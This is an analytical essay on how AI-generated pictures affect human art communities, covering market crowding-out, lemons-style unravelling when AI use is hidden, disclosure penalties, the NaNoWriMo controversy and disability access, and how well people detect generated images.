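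The best recent evidence on whether generated work can hurt people who don't use AI comes from books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that books containing AI text sell relatively little on average, but there are so many of them that together they depress sales of human-written books. If the same is true of pictures, weak generated work could harm a gallery's human artists even if few people like each piece. The effect on galleries could be smaller, though, because a book takes money to buy and hours to read, while looking at one more picture takes almost no money or time.

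### Posting less and drawing less

An artist who uploads fewer pictures may be hiding work, posting it elsewhere or drawing less, and only drawing less directly reduces practice.

Lin's Instagram results suggest that artists hid their work, at least among established artists on DeviantArt. Artists could also move easily, since 77% of those in Lin's main comparison listed an account on another platform. Kim and colleagues couldn't see what Pixiv's artists posted elsewhere. Wei and Tyson attribute part of a May 2023 fall in human-made uploads to artists leaving Pixiv in protest, and those artists may well have kept drawing.

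The Pixiv data could also understate the losses. Kim and colleagues follow each artist from their first post to their last, so artists who quit drop out of the data after their last post. The 10.1% fall therefore measures only how much less artists posted while they were still active. If more illustrators than comic artists quit, the full loss was larger.

These studies make a strong case that generated work can take attention and sales from human work. The stock-image marketplace has the best comparison group, and bookmarks on Pixiv fell most where generated pictures were most common. The evidence that artists upload less to a site after generators arrive is also fairly good, though some do so to protect their work from being used for training. This supports the craft argument's premise that generated work takes some of the rewards that keep people practising, but it doesn't establish the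 next premise, that they practise less as a result.

The evidence is thinnest for beginners, who matter most to that premise. Lin studied artists whom DeviantArt had already featured, and Kim and colleagues studied people who were on Pixiv before the launch. The less active half of the Pixiv illustrators, which probably includes many beginners, posted more. Wei and Tyson counted newcomers and found only a small fall, but they had no comparison group. None of these studies measured how well anyone drew, and Kim and colleagues didn't have the pictures because Pixiv restricts their collection.

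Whether crowding out damages a community also depends on who leaves. In the stock-image marketplace, the predicted sales of new human-made images rose by about 2%, which suggests that weaker sellers gave up. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) quotes Goldberg describing this as what competition should do: "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." That is a reasonable outcome for people buying pictures, but it could be the worst one for a forum that teaches people to draw, because almost everyone who draws well once drew badly.

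## The argument that undisclosed generated work erodes trust

According to the trust argument, people who pass off generated pictures as drawings harm a forum even if its members keep drawing as much as ever. Members care how an artist made a picture but usually can't tell by looking, so they take the artist's word for it. Once they know some people lie, they believe everyone a little less. Honest artists then get less money and credit for the same work, and some leave.

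### Relying on a claim and trusting an artist

Passing off a generated picture as a drawing can let down viewers who relied on a factual claim about how the artist made it, trusted the artist to be sincere, or both.

Nguyen (2021), in *Trust and Sincerity in Art*, uses a bookshelf to distinguish reliance from trust. If the shelf collapses, you are disappointed but don't feel betrayed by it. If Ikea had implied that the shelf could bear the load, you could reasonably blame Ikea. Nguyen adopts the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account, in which trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. People can make such commitments without saying so, often just by taking on a role.

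An artist who writes "drawn by hand" under a generated picture betrays the people who believe it. Posting the picture without a label is a betrayal only if posting it in that setting implies that a person made it. On Newgrounds, where only a picture's creator may submit it, uploading a picture amounts to claiming to have made it. On a wallpaper site with no rule about AI, a viewer who assumes that a person drew the picture is mistaken, but nobody has broken a commitment.

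Nguyen's main subject is sincerity, which means acting for aesthetic reasons and not just for money or status. Listeners often forgive a musician whose bold experiment fails, but feel betrayed by a sellout. A sincere artist doesn't have to care about the audience. Nguyen trusts the jazz saxophonist John Coltrane to follow his own musical sense and mostly forget about his listeners.

Nguyen gives two reasons for wanting artists to follow their own taste. It encourages originality, because an artist committed only to success would keep repeating what works. It also lets people discover that they share a taste. When you love an odd green shadow in a stranger's painting, you have found something in common if the stranger put it there because they love it too, but not if they chose it because a survey found that people like you enjoy green shadows.

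Hidden AI use can spoil that discovery, because the model may have produced the green shadow without the user noticing it. But using a generator isn't insincere in itself, and someone who draws every line by hand can pander to an audience.

Hiding AI use can also change what people make. For *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow and colleagues asked design students to make two pictures about beauty with an image generator. The students were to assume that viewers wouldn't know about the AI in the first picture but would in the second. Ten students tried to avoid AI errors in the first picture, and none did in the second. Three tried for something beyond realism in the first, compared with 16 in the second. The order may explain part of this, since the students had more practice by the second picture. Nine students had a specific image in mind for the first picture, compared with three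 for the second, so they weren't thinking less about their work when the AI was hidden. But someone who drops a strange idea because it might reveal the AI isn't making that choice on aesthetic grounds.

Trust also affects how much effort viewers put in. Nguyen points out that difficult art can look like bad art at first, so people need a reason to keep looking, and trust in the artist can be that reason. A forum member baffled by a drawing's composition has reason to study it for ten minutes if someone probably meant it, but much less reason if it may be an accident that nobody noticed.

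### Why buyers can't check

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of search goods, which buyers can inspect before purchase, and wine as an example of experience goods, which they can judge only afterwards. Credence goods, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), have qualities that buyers may never be able to judge. Car repair is a standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

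A commissioned portrait has qualities of all three kinds. The buyer can judge the artist's style from samples and can see on delivery whether the character has the right hair, but may never learn whether the artist drew the portrait. An artist whom Shen and colleagues interviewed for their study of a Chinese commission community imagined being a buyer who accepts a piece, happily posts it online, "and then people say it is AI".

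### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how this kind of uncertainty can destroy a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average car on sale then gets worse, so the price falls further.

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and buyers value it at 1.5*x*. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth only 0.75*p* to buyers, so nobody will pay *p*. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to buyers. No cars are sold, although buyers value every car more than its owner does.

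The same reasoning applies to commissions. Suppose buyers value a human-made commission at 100 and a generated one at 20, and can't tell them apart. If a share *q* of the commissions on offer is generated, the average one is worth

100(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 100 − 80*q*

and buyers won't pay more than that. An artist whose time and materials cost 60 makes a profit of 20 when a quarter of the commissions are generated, breaks even when half are, and leaves once *q* exceeds 0.5. If all the artists have the same cost, they all leave and the price drops to 20.

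Artists' costs differ, so they may leave one by one. For example, a market might have three people who sell generated work and seven artists with costs of 40, 50, 55, 68, 72, 75 and 80. If the price starts at 76, only the artist whose cost is 80 leaves at first. The generated share then rises to a third and the price falls to about 73, so the artist whose cost is 75 leaves too. The next two follow, and the price settles at 60 with three artists left.

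Every buyer who would have paid 100 for a portrait that costs 60 to draw also loses something, even if nobody cheated them. Akerlof stressed this wider loss, writing that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market".

The result depends heavily on how much buyers dislike generated work. If they value a generated commission at *v*, the artist whose cost is 60 leaves once *q* exceeds 40/(100 − *v*). If *v* is 60 or more, deception alone can't drive that artist out. Horton's team found price gaps in two of its labelling experiments. With one of those gaps the artist would always stay, and with the other the artist would leave only if *q* exceeded about 0.65. If buyers are as indifferent to the label as people were in the experiments with real money, the market won't unravel at all. Commission buyers may well care more than that, but the figure of 20 is an assumption.

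Sellers in the stock-image marketplace had to label generated images, so the losses there are not evidence of a lemons problem either. Ordinary competition better explains why human sellers left.

Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A commission artist can promise a refund if the work turns out to be generated, but this helps only if someone can prove it. A well-known artist has a reputation to lose, while someone with a new account has very little. One of Shen's interviewees said of a person caught using AI, "if he can open one new account he can open five". Platforms can certify artists, but interviewees had come across suspected AI work in certified pools too.

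Buyers can also stick to artists they already know. Akerlof quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay but hesitated to give it to strangers. Sticking to known artists protects buyers and established artists, but it leaves newcomers to sell at the discounted price.

### Proof as a signal

Honest artists can try to set themselves apart with process evidence, such as sketches, layer files or a recording. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed the standard theory of when such a signal works. Employers can't see how productive an applicant is, so they look at education. In the basic model, as *Signaling to Experts* summarises it, education is purely wasteful but harder for less productive workers to obtain. It can therefore show who is productive even if it teaches nothing useful.

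Suppose buyers pay 100 for a commission with convincing proof that a person made it, and 20 for one without. An artist who spends 60 on the drawing can afford up to 40 for the proof. Someone selling generated work earns 80 more by faking the proof. If proof costs the artist no more than 40 and faking it costs at least 80, honest artists stay and imitators sell their work as unproven.

Now suppose real proof costs 10 and faking it gets cheaper. If there are many potential imitators, they will keep faking proof until the price of a "proven" commission falls to 20 plus the cost of faking, when faking is no longer profitable.

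| Cost of faking proof | Share of "proven" work that is generated | Price of "proven" work | Honest artist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 100 | 30 |
| 60 | 25% | 80 | 10 |
| 50 | 37.5% | 70 | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 60 | −10, so the artist leaves |

In this example, faking proof has to cost at least 40 more than producing real proof to keep honest artists in the market. Making real proof cheaper helps, but if faking it costs less than 40, even free proof isn't enough.

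Something like this seems to have happened in the community that Shen and colleagues studied. Artists under suspicion used to share process videos or layer files, but interviewees believed that this evidence had lost credibility as it became easier to fake. Some members turned to live drawing challenges instead.

### Whether labels would be enough

The trust argument is mainly an objection to concealment, since an artist who discloses that a background was generated deceives nobody. If concealment is the whole problem, a community can require labels and doesn't need to ban generated work.

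An obvious objection to labels is that people can lie on them. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, note that dishonest sellers turn language into "cheap talk", so buyers learn nothing from what anyone says. They find that having some honest sellers makes trade more likely only if a traceability condition also holds.

Even so, imperfect labels can help. In a hypothetical market with 50 drawn commissions and 50 generated ones, the price without labels is 60. If 30 of the generated commissions are honestly labeled, the unlabeled group contains 50 drawings and 20 generated pictures. Its price rises to about 77, and an artist whose cost is 60 can now make a profit. The weakness is that a seller who discloses AI use gets 20, while one who hides it gets about 77.

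A ban has the same weakness, because moderators still have to find the people who lie. If the 30 honest users leave when the community bans generated work, the price of the remaining work is again 77, but if they stay and hide their AI use, it is 60. Considering trust alone, a ban is better than labels only if it deters some of the 20 who would have ignored a labelling rule.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

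Recent experiments suggest that people have good reason to worry about admitting AI use. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on tasks ranging from communications to artistry. People who disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less than people who didn't, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop in trust was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

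In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) describes experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a person had reviewed the output, didn't prevent the drop. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins similarly found an "AI penalty" both for text written entirely by AI and for text that AI had only helped to write.

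Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. Whether honesty pays therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a seller can get 20 for a labeled picture or 77 for an unlabeled one, and has to refund the buyer if caught. Hiding the AI use earns more on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about 74%. If getting caught also costs 200 in lost future commissions, that threshold falls to about 21%. A community can therefore encourage honest labels by making exposure costly, but only if it can reliably identify hidden AI use, since otherwise it will also punish innocent artists.

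These experiments don't show that disclosure is bad for a community. If clients trusted a designer partly because they assumed no AI was involved, some of that trust was misplaced, and losing it made their beliefs more accurate. The experiments compare people who disclose with people who stay silent, so they don't measure whether members can rely on the labels and on unlabeled work, which matters more to a community. The penalty may also be smaller among people who have known each other for years, and it could shrink as AI use becomes more ordinary.

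### What clients and freelancers expect

Much hidden AI use may not be deliberate deception. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 41 freelancers, followed by surveys of 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Of those interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only if a client asked, while five preferred to disclose it upfront. In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would.

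The freelancers often assumed that clients already knew they used AI. Nearly two-thirds thought clients could usually spot AI use from the work itself, but clients rated their confidence in doing so at only 3.11 out of 5. One freelancer said that if clients didn't mention AI, "I assume that's a silent 'yes'". On Hawley's account, such clients are relying on a commitment that their freelancers don't think they have made, and the clients may still feel betrayed.

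Written rules helped less than one might expect. The team showed clients' AI policies to another 100 freelancers, who often misread them, especially when a policy allowed AI for some tasks but not others. Clients and freelancers disagreed about which tasks were minor. All the clients considered coming up with ideas a major task, for example, while many freelancers considered it minor if they used AI only for early brainstorming. An artist who generates ten rough compositions before drawing one by hand could easily have the same disagreement with a buyer.

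Bans made freelancers less willing to disclose AI use. Clients who prohibited AI still expected freelancers who broke the rule to say so, but freelancers often reasoned that disclosure would only confirm their misconduct. They were more willing to disclose when the policy encouraged AI. Some of the 30 honest users in the earlier example might therefore respond to a ban by staying and keeping quiet instead of leaving.

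Hwang and colleagues studied freelancers in many trades, most of whose clients welcomed AI in some form. Members of the commission community Shen studied strongly discouraged AI use and expected artists to oppose it publicly, so an artist there could hardly mistake a buyer's silence for permission to generate a whole picture. But even those members disagreed about whether tracing a generated image, using one as a pose reference or painting with automated brushes counted as AI use.

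### How suspicion hurts honest artists

The price in the lemons example depends on the share of work that buyers believe is generated, whatever the true share. Suppose buyers believe six in ten commissions are generated when only one in ten is. They will pay only 52, so the artists whose cost is 60 will leave, and nearly all the remaining work will be generated. A community that constantly warns its members about hidden AI can therefore cause some of the harm it is trying to prevent.

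Proof can become a burden in the same way. If one commission in ten is generated and buyers know this, they pay 92 when no artist supplies proof, so the deception costs each honest artist 8. If the honest artists then all start supplying proof at a cost of 20, each is 12 worse off than before. None can safely stop, because buyers now assume that unproven work is generated. Some of Shen's interviewees said they kept archives of sketches, project files and recordings in case they needed to defend themselves.

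Suspicion probably harms beginners most because they have no established reputation. Hwang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge novices more harshly than established professionals when they think AI was involved. Beginners are also likely to improve suddenly or produce uneven work, and Shen's interviewees treated both uneven finish and departures from an artist's earlier work as signs of AI.

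Established artists have a reason to be cautious too. Shen and colleagues warn that artists may avoid experimenting because a sudden change of style attracts suspicion. Nguyen wants artists to feel free to make such changes, as Miles Davis did when he moved from hard bop to modal jazz and later to fusion. An illustrator who made a similar change today might have to convince buyers that the new pictures were their own work.

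## The argument that bans on AI tools exclude people

The craft and trust arguments are about harm to people who already belong to an art community. The exclusion argument is about people who would like to take part but can't, because the rules forbid the tools they need. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people can take part in an art community only with generative AI, or can take part on fair terms only with it.
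2. A ban on generative AI therefore keeps these people out or puts them at a disadvantage.
3. Their loss outweighs whatever the ban protects.
4. So the community shouldn't ban generative AI.

The first premise covers two situations. Someone who can't control a stylus by any means can't submit a drawing. Someone with chronic pain may manage an hour of drawing a week, which is enough to post in a gallery but not to finish an entry for a three-day contest. A longer deadline would solve only the second person's problem.

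The second premise depends on how much the ban covers. If a gallery rejects only generated pictures, members can still comment, post other work and use a chatbot to write to clients. A ban on AI at every stage may affect many more people.

### Disability, money, language and training

The argument is strongest when it concerns disability, because practice can't remove some barriers. *One Step Forward or One Step Back* (Meier, 2023) describes Sean Aaberg, a board-game designer known for vivid fantasy drawings. A stroke in 2018 severely affected the left side of his body, and he later used Midjourney to render drawings he could no longer make independently. Meier relies on someone else's article about Aaberg and doesn't establish whether other tools would have worked for him. But Aaberg had already learned to draw, so the objection that people use generators to avoid practice doesn't apply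 to him.

The argument that bans exclude people who lack money is weaker than it seems, because pencils and paper are cheap. One of the five artists interviewed for *How Do Disabled Visual Artists Use GenAI Tools for Business Administration Tasks?* (Hayward, Vincenzi and colleagues, 2025) found $30 a month for AI tools excessive. The argument works better for people who need pictures but don't want to draw them, such as a writer who can't afford an illustrator for a comic. A ban keeps that comic off the site. However, the writer is in much the same position as a client, and the illustrator who loses the job may be poor too.

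Language barriers affect the work around a picture, such as correspondence, more than the picture itself. *Painting with Cameras and Drawing with Text*, by Bennett, Shelby and colleagues (2024), includes an interview with Jules Dameron, a film and theatre worker whose first language is American Sign Language. He uses ChatGPT for correspondence because people have long judged Deaf writers harshly for their English. A ban on generated pictures wouldn't affect him, but a ban that also covers text, like Unvale's, might. Prompts can also create a language barrier. A deaf designer in Hayward's study had trouble with text-based AI tools because the grammar of British Sign Language differs from that of English.

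Lack of time or training is the weakest ground for saying that bans exclude people, although it probably applies to the most people. Peng (2025) describes the hope that image models will open art-making to novices. But everyone starts without training, so an exemption for untrained people would cover all beginners and leave the ban with little effect. Under a ban, beginners can still post the drawings they can make. Peng also notes that novices often make art to explore new capabilities, which they may miss out on if a model does the drawing.

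People who lack time because they work two jobs or care for a relative deserve more sympathy. But a community can offer them longer deadlines or a beginners' section without changing what it asks people to do.

### The NaNoWriMo dispute

The best-known public use of the exclusion argument came from National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), a writing community that began in 1999 as a challenge to write 50,000 words of a novel in a month. It became a nonprofit in 2005 and at its height attracted hundreds of thousands of writers a year, according to Publishers Weekly (2025).

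In 2023, NaNoWriMo's organisers described "winning" as a personal achievement based on the honour system. They said participants were welcome to use AI to assist their creative process, but that having ChatGPT write the entire novel would "defeat the purpose of the challenge". 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’* contrasts this mild position with the statement the organisers published at the end of August 2024, which still neither supported nor condemned any approach to writing but added that "the categorical condemnation of Artificial Intelligence has classist and ableist undertones".

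They gave three reasons, which Aftermath's *You Don’t Need AI To Write A Novel* reproduces. Some writers can't afford to hire a person to give feedback. Some need help because of their abilities, education or command of the language. And publishers are less likely to offer contracts to writers from underrepresented minorities, who may then have to pay to publish their own work. Aftermath's writer accepted that these problems were real but asked how AI would solve them, since a chatbot can't offer a publishing contract.

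Four members of NaNoWriMo's writers' board, including the novelists Daniel José Older and Cass Morris, publicly resigned within days, according to WIRED's *NaNoWriMo Organizers Said It Was Classist and Ableist to Condemn AI*. Ellipsus, a writing-software company that opposes generative AI, withdrew its sponsorship. VentureBeat reported that the author Maureen Johnson left the board of the Young Writers Program, citing concern that the organisation might use writers' work to train AI.

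Some of the angriest replies came from disabled writers. C. L. Polk, a fantasy author who identifies as disabled, took the statement to imply that "disabled people don't have what it takes to create art". Jenai May, who is neurodivergent and had volunteered for NaNoWriMo for about a decade, told WIRED that many writers in her region were poor or disabled. She called the idea that they should use AI to write well "disgusting".

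Others challenged the argument about money. In Scribendi's *No More NaNoWriMo* (2024), Morris pointed out that writers can join critique groups for free, and that NaNoWriMo's whole purpose had seemed to be connecting writers. The same reply works for an art forum, where members already give each other free feedback.

The organisers had made two separate claims, that they wouldn't police how people wrote and that categorical opponents of AI were overlooking, or even showing, prejudice. Mignon Fogarty, known as Grammar Girl, also left the board, but she didn't object to the first claim. Friedman, a publishing journalist, reported that Fogarty thought people had legitimate reasons for opposing AI that had nothing to do with class or disability. Not policing how people wrote also did little harm to other participants, since nobody lost a prize when someone else generated a draft. The exclusion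 argument is therefore easier to accept there than in a contest with one winner.

NaNoWriMo revised the statement several times. It first added a paragraph about "bad actors" who harm writers. It then removed the accusation and referred to "tools that leverage AI". Holloway, in *NaNoWriMo Faces a Backlash Over AI Writing Policy and Issues Response*, read this as a shift towards aids such as spelling and grammar checkers. The organisers also wrote that "not being more careful about our wording was a bad decision", as quoted in the student newspaper Norse Notes. They denied meaning that disabled people need AI to write.

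On March 31, 2025, NaNoWriMo announced that it was shutting down. Most of the evidence points to older problems, though the row over AI probably made it harder to raise money. Kilby Blades, the interim executive director, cited a six-year decline in participation, and Friedman reports that the organisation had run a deficit in four of the previous six years. It had also closed its forums after complaints in 2023 that staff had mishandled a child-endangerment accusation about a volunteer, according to Reactor.

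Fundraising in 2023 fell $245,000 short of expectations, and sponsorship income dropped by nearly $200,000 between March 2023 and March 2024, according to a participant's summary of Blades's closing video reposted in Writing in Pierce's *An Update from the NaNoWriMo HQ from March 31, 2025* (2025). Both losses came before the AI statement. Blades had reason to play down a mistake made under her leadership, but the closure is still poor evidence that accepting AI ruins a community.

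### What disabled artists use AI for

Bennett and colleagues, all researchers at Google, interviewed ten disabled people who did creative work, from leatherwork to film. Each interview lasted 90 minutes and covered two or three projects in detail. Most of the ten used AI in some way, but a ban on generated pictures would clearly affect only one of them:

| Use of AI | People | Would a ban on generated pictures affect it? |
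|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No |
| Correspondence only | 1 | No |
| Reference material and ideas only | 4 | Only if the ban covers reference use |
| Training computer-vision models for installations | 1 | Probably not |
| Accessibility workarounds and music experiments | 1 | No |
| Text and image generators for creative expression | 1 | Yes |

Danielle Montour, who is blind, asked chatbots for a dog made of geometric shapes, in a file format her embosser could print as raised dots. The embosser turns colours into dots of different heights, so she asked for a red tail, blue eyes and yellow ears that she could tell apart by touch. A chatbot also described which shape it had used for each part, which taught her how a picture fits together. AI gave her access to visual art that she would otherwise have had trouble getting, as the exclusion argument says it can.

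Montour's history also shows how other people's low expectations can exclude someone. At school, her teachers always sent her to the pottery wheel. She started drawing at 19, without AI, after a sighted art teacher insisted that blind people could draw.

Other participants changed their methods or materials. Michelle Miles found it hard to load and carry film cameras, so she fixed a lens above a dish and filmed paints mixing in it. For an order of 100 bookmarks, Meredith Clark, a leatherworker with repetitive stress injuries, bought one stamp of the whole design instead of stamping each letter. Such solutions took thought and sometimes money, and may not be possible for every disabled artist, but they show that a community shouldn't assume AI is the only way to make art accessible.

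*Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists*, by Raman and Brady (2024), reports mixed reactions from six artists, five of them legally blind and one totally blind. None had used Midjourney before. Each artist supplied prompts, and a sighted researcher entered them and described the results when asked. A graphic designer who was losing her sight thought she might clean up her pictures with AI if Photoshop became too hard to use. Another artist drew inspiration from the images. But when a potter asked for a hand-shaped mask with rings spelling "dream" in braille, Midjourney got the braille wrong.

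Newer models may do better with braille, but however good the model is, a blind artist still has to rely on a person or another AI system to describe the picture in order to check it. Artists in Hayward's study also reported that AI tools often didn't work with eye tracking or switch controls, which some people with physical disabilities use in place of a mouse, so allowing AI tools doesn't guarantee that these people can use them.

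Hayward and colleagues asked mainly about administration, such as marketing and tracking vendors and dates. One artist with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, said AI made this work less exhausting and left more energy for other goals. A gallery can ban generated pictures without taking away this substantial benefit. Another artist, who has autism and ADHD, could see that AI would help with organisation but opposed using it because companies had trained it on artists' work without consent, which the artist called "art theft".

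### Who took part in the research

In Jiang and colleagues' survey of 378 professional artists, by contrast, 99% of respondents disliked generative AI and 88% never used image generators in their work. Of the 367 who answered a question about disability, 90 (25%) identified as disabled.

The survey has no separate figures for disabled artists' opinions, but the totals allow a rough estimate. If 99% of 378 people disliked generative AI, only about four didn't. Even if all four were disabled, 86 of the 90 disabled respondents disliked it. Every question was optional, so the exact number could differ slightly. In this sample, disabled artists can't have been much more favourable than anyone else.

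But the sample probably leans against AI, as the researchers acknowledge. The first author, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited people through trusted contacts, social media and flyers at an artists' convention.

The survey also left out the people the exclusion argument is mainly about. Only people who had earned money from visual art could take part, so someone whose disability had kept them from making art wasn't eligible.

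The interview studies have the opposite problem. Bennett and colleagues recruited partly from people who had agreed to hear about Google's research, and chose participants with varied experiences of AI. Hayward and colleagues looked for people who had used generative AI or at least knew about it. Jiang and colleagues point out that the strongest critics of AI may not volunteer for studies of its use. The interviews are good evidence that some disabled artists benefit from AI, but a gallery can't use them to estimate how many of its members do.

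A better survey would randomly sample disabled people, including those who had given up art or never tried it. It would ask what had stopped them, which tools they had tried, and whether any community's rules had excluded them.

The existing survey raises a problem for the third premise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that art may be a relatively accessible career for disabled people because much of it takes place outside in-person, salaried jobs. If those artists lose commissions to AI-generated work, some of the people a ban protects are also disabled. Nobody has measured whether bans help more disabled people than they exclude.

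### Reasonable modification and fundamental alteration

American disability law offers a way to compare what a person needs with what a rule protects. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a business open to the public must make "reasonable modifications" that disabled people need to use its services. The text reproduced by ILRU, a centre for independent living, exempts changes that would "fundamentally alter the nature" of what the business offers. The law may not apply to a hobby forum, but any community can ask whether changing a rule to meet a disabled person's needs would fundamentally alter what it offers.

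The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to professional golf in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001). Casey Martin had a circulatory disorder that made walking a course painful and dangerous, and he asked to use a golf cart. The PGA Tour required players to walk and argued that the resulting fatigue was part of the competition. The Court ruled for Martin, seven to two.

The Court said a change could fundamentally alter a tournament in two ways. It could change something essential to golf, such as the diameter of the hole, even if it affected every player equally. Or it could be a smaller change that gave the disabled player an advantage over the others as well as access. The cart did neither, because golf is mainly about hitting the ball, and the trial court had found that Martin got more tired with a cart than his competitors did walking. According to the opinion, as quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal's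 *00-24 PGA Tour Inc. v. Martin* (2001), an exception to a "peripheral" rule isn't a fundamental alteration if it leaves the rule's purpose intact.

Martin used a cart but still had to hit every ball himself. AI resembles his cart when it describes a canvas to a blind painter, breaks a project into manageable steps or answers a client's email. An image model that draws the figure is more like a machine that takes the shot. Most of the people Bennett interviewed used AI more like a cart, and a rule against AI at any stage would affect them and bring little benefit to anyone else.

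Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his dissent in PGA Tour v. Martin that the rules of games are arbitrary, so no court can say which of them are essential. Art communities face a similar difficulty, because a site could call its AI ban essential just to avoid making exceptions. One check is whether the site applies the same principle elsewhere. The PGA Tour allowed carts in the early stages of its qualifying tournament, which made it harder to argue that walking was essential to the game. A contest that lets entrants trace photographs and buy ready-made backgrounds would also have trouble arguing that the artist must make every part of the picture by hand.

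### What is fundamental to a contest, a gallery and a forum

A drawing contest is the easiest case because the judges are comparing how well people draw. An image model that produces the drawing replaces that skill, however good the entrant's reason for using it. With accommodations such as a longer deadline or a mouth-held stylus, the entrant still does the drawing.

Tools that correct a drawing are harder to judge. Suppose an artist with a tremor uses software to steady the lines. If the software only removes the wobble, it lets the artist compete. If it also fixes the anatomy and adds convincing light, it gives the artist an advantage over competitors who had to learn those skills. The organisers would have to look at what the tool added to the entry.

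The answer also depends on what the judges reward. In a contest for the best character idea, the polish of the picture may matter little, and the organisers could let entrants use a model to turn a rough sketch into a finished picture. They could also tell everyone to submit rough sketches, which would help people who can't produce a polished drawing and wouldn't require anyone to use AI.

Admitting generated pictures changes what a gallery offers if it exists to show art made by people, as Newgrounds does. In a gallery meant to show interesting fantasy art, a labeled picture by someone in Aaberg's position, an illustrator who has had a stroke, changes very little. Concern about a flood of uploads isn't a good reason to refuse him, because a daily limit would prevent one. The objection to training on unlicensed work still applies, since Aaberg used Midjourney.

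People come to a social forum mainly to talk and to share things they enjoy. If members of a role-playing group post portraits of their characters, someone who can't draw may feel left out, and a generated portrait doesn't spoil the game for the others, so the case for allowing it is strong. But a ban also does less harm there than the exclusion argument suggests, since a member without a portrait can still play, talk and describe the character in words.

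Even if the first two premises are true, they may support only an exception to a ban. Martin won the right to use a cart, while the other players still had to walk. A community could likewise let a particular artist use a particular tool and keep its rule for everyone else.

Exceptions also create problems. According to LexPlug's *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Martin*, the law requires an individual inquiry into each request. A professional sports tour has the resources for that, but a volunteer moderator has no training in assessing disabilities, and members may reasonably refuse to share their medical history with a stranger. Some would stay away rather than ask. Communities therefore have a practical reason to let everyone use AI in helpful ways that don't replace the skill the community cares about.

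### Whether the argument uses disabled people as cover

Older accused NaNoWriMo of using the language of real injustice as a "shield" for business interests. One of its sponsors, ProWritingAid, sold AI writing features, and critics suspected that this sponsorship had shaped the statement. Blades later responded that the organisation had turned down most of the AI companies that approached it. Literary Hub's *NaNoWriMo defends writing with AI and pisses off the whole internet* (2024) suggests, more charitably, that the organisers wanted to welcome as many writers as possible and saw rules about tools as outside their mission.

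The exclusion argument could be true even if the people making it had bad motives, just as a company that profits from wheelchair ramps can be right that a building needs one. But motives are a reason to ask for evidence, and in its statement NaNoWriMo didn't name any disabled writer who needed AI or explain what the writer needed it for.

One way to test whether an opponent of a ban is using disabled people as a pretext is to offer disabled people an exception. If the opponent replies that everyone should be free to use generators, disability isn't their main reason. They may have a good case based on artistic freedom, but they should make it directly. If they object that disabled artists would have to reveal private medical information, their concern is still about access.

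People who oppose AI sometimes speak for disabled artists too. Morris, for example, cited disabled friends as evidence that generative AI doesn't help disabled people write. Polk and May are in a better position to object because they belong to the group the statement described. So is El Bancroft, who wrote in the Australian student magazine Semper Floreat as a disabled, low-income artist. Bancroft found it offensive to suggest that disabled people can make art only with AI, and listed artists who paint by mouth or without sight.

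Those examples refute the claim that disabled people in general need AI to make art, but not the narrower claim that some do. John Bramblitt is a blind painter on Bancroft's list, but Montour may still benefit from a chatbot that helps her make a picture she can touch. Bennett and colleagues share the concern about artists' pay but criticize the slogan "AI art is not art", arguing that defining art by its tools can exclude disabled artists whose methods look unusual.

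One of the interviewees, M Eilo, has a long-term memory disability and trained a model to recognise pages of their own journals and play matching video diaries, then exhibited the result as an installation. Eilo takes a broad view of art ("draw the art tent as big as you could possibly draw it"), but wants artists who use an image generator to include its exact name in their list of materials, as they would rope or acrylic paint.

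## Proving that a work is human-made, and the cost of false accusations

The exclusion argument concerns people who want to use AI, but a rule about AI can also shut out people who never used it, if moderators or other members wrongly decide that they did. How often that happens depends on how well people can recognise generated pictures and how many there are.

### How well people can tell

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments that some 12,500 people made in an online quiz from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab during one week of August 2024. Players saw 15 pictures, one at a time, and guessed whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The totals imply that they called roughly 40% of the real pictures fake. The three pictures that fooled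 the most players were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were right for a photograph of U.S. troops in Afghanistan, which had odd light and a helicopter whose rotor blades seemed frozen.

The quiz used photographs and imitations of them, but people do about as well with art. The average score was 60.6% in the public test of 50 pictures that Chen and colleagues analysed. Respondents mistook 42% of the generated pictures for human work and 37% of the human pictures for AI. When asked which picture they were most confident a person had made, 30% chose a generated one. The respondents most hostile to AI art scored 63.9%, only slightly higher than the 60.3% scored by those most favourable to it.

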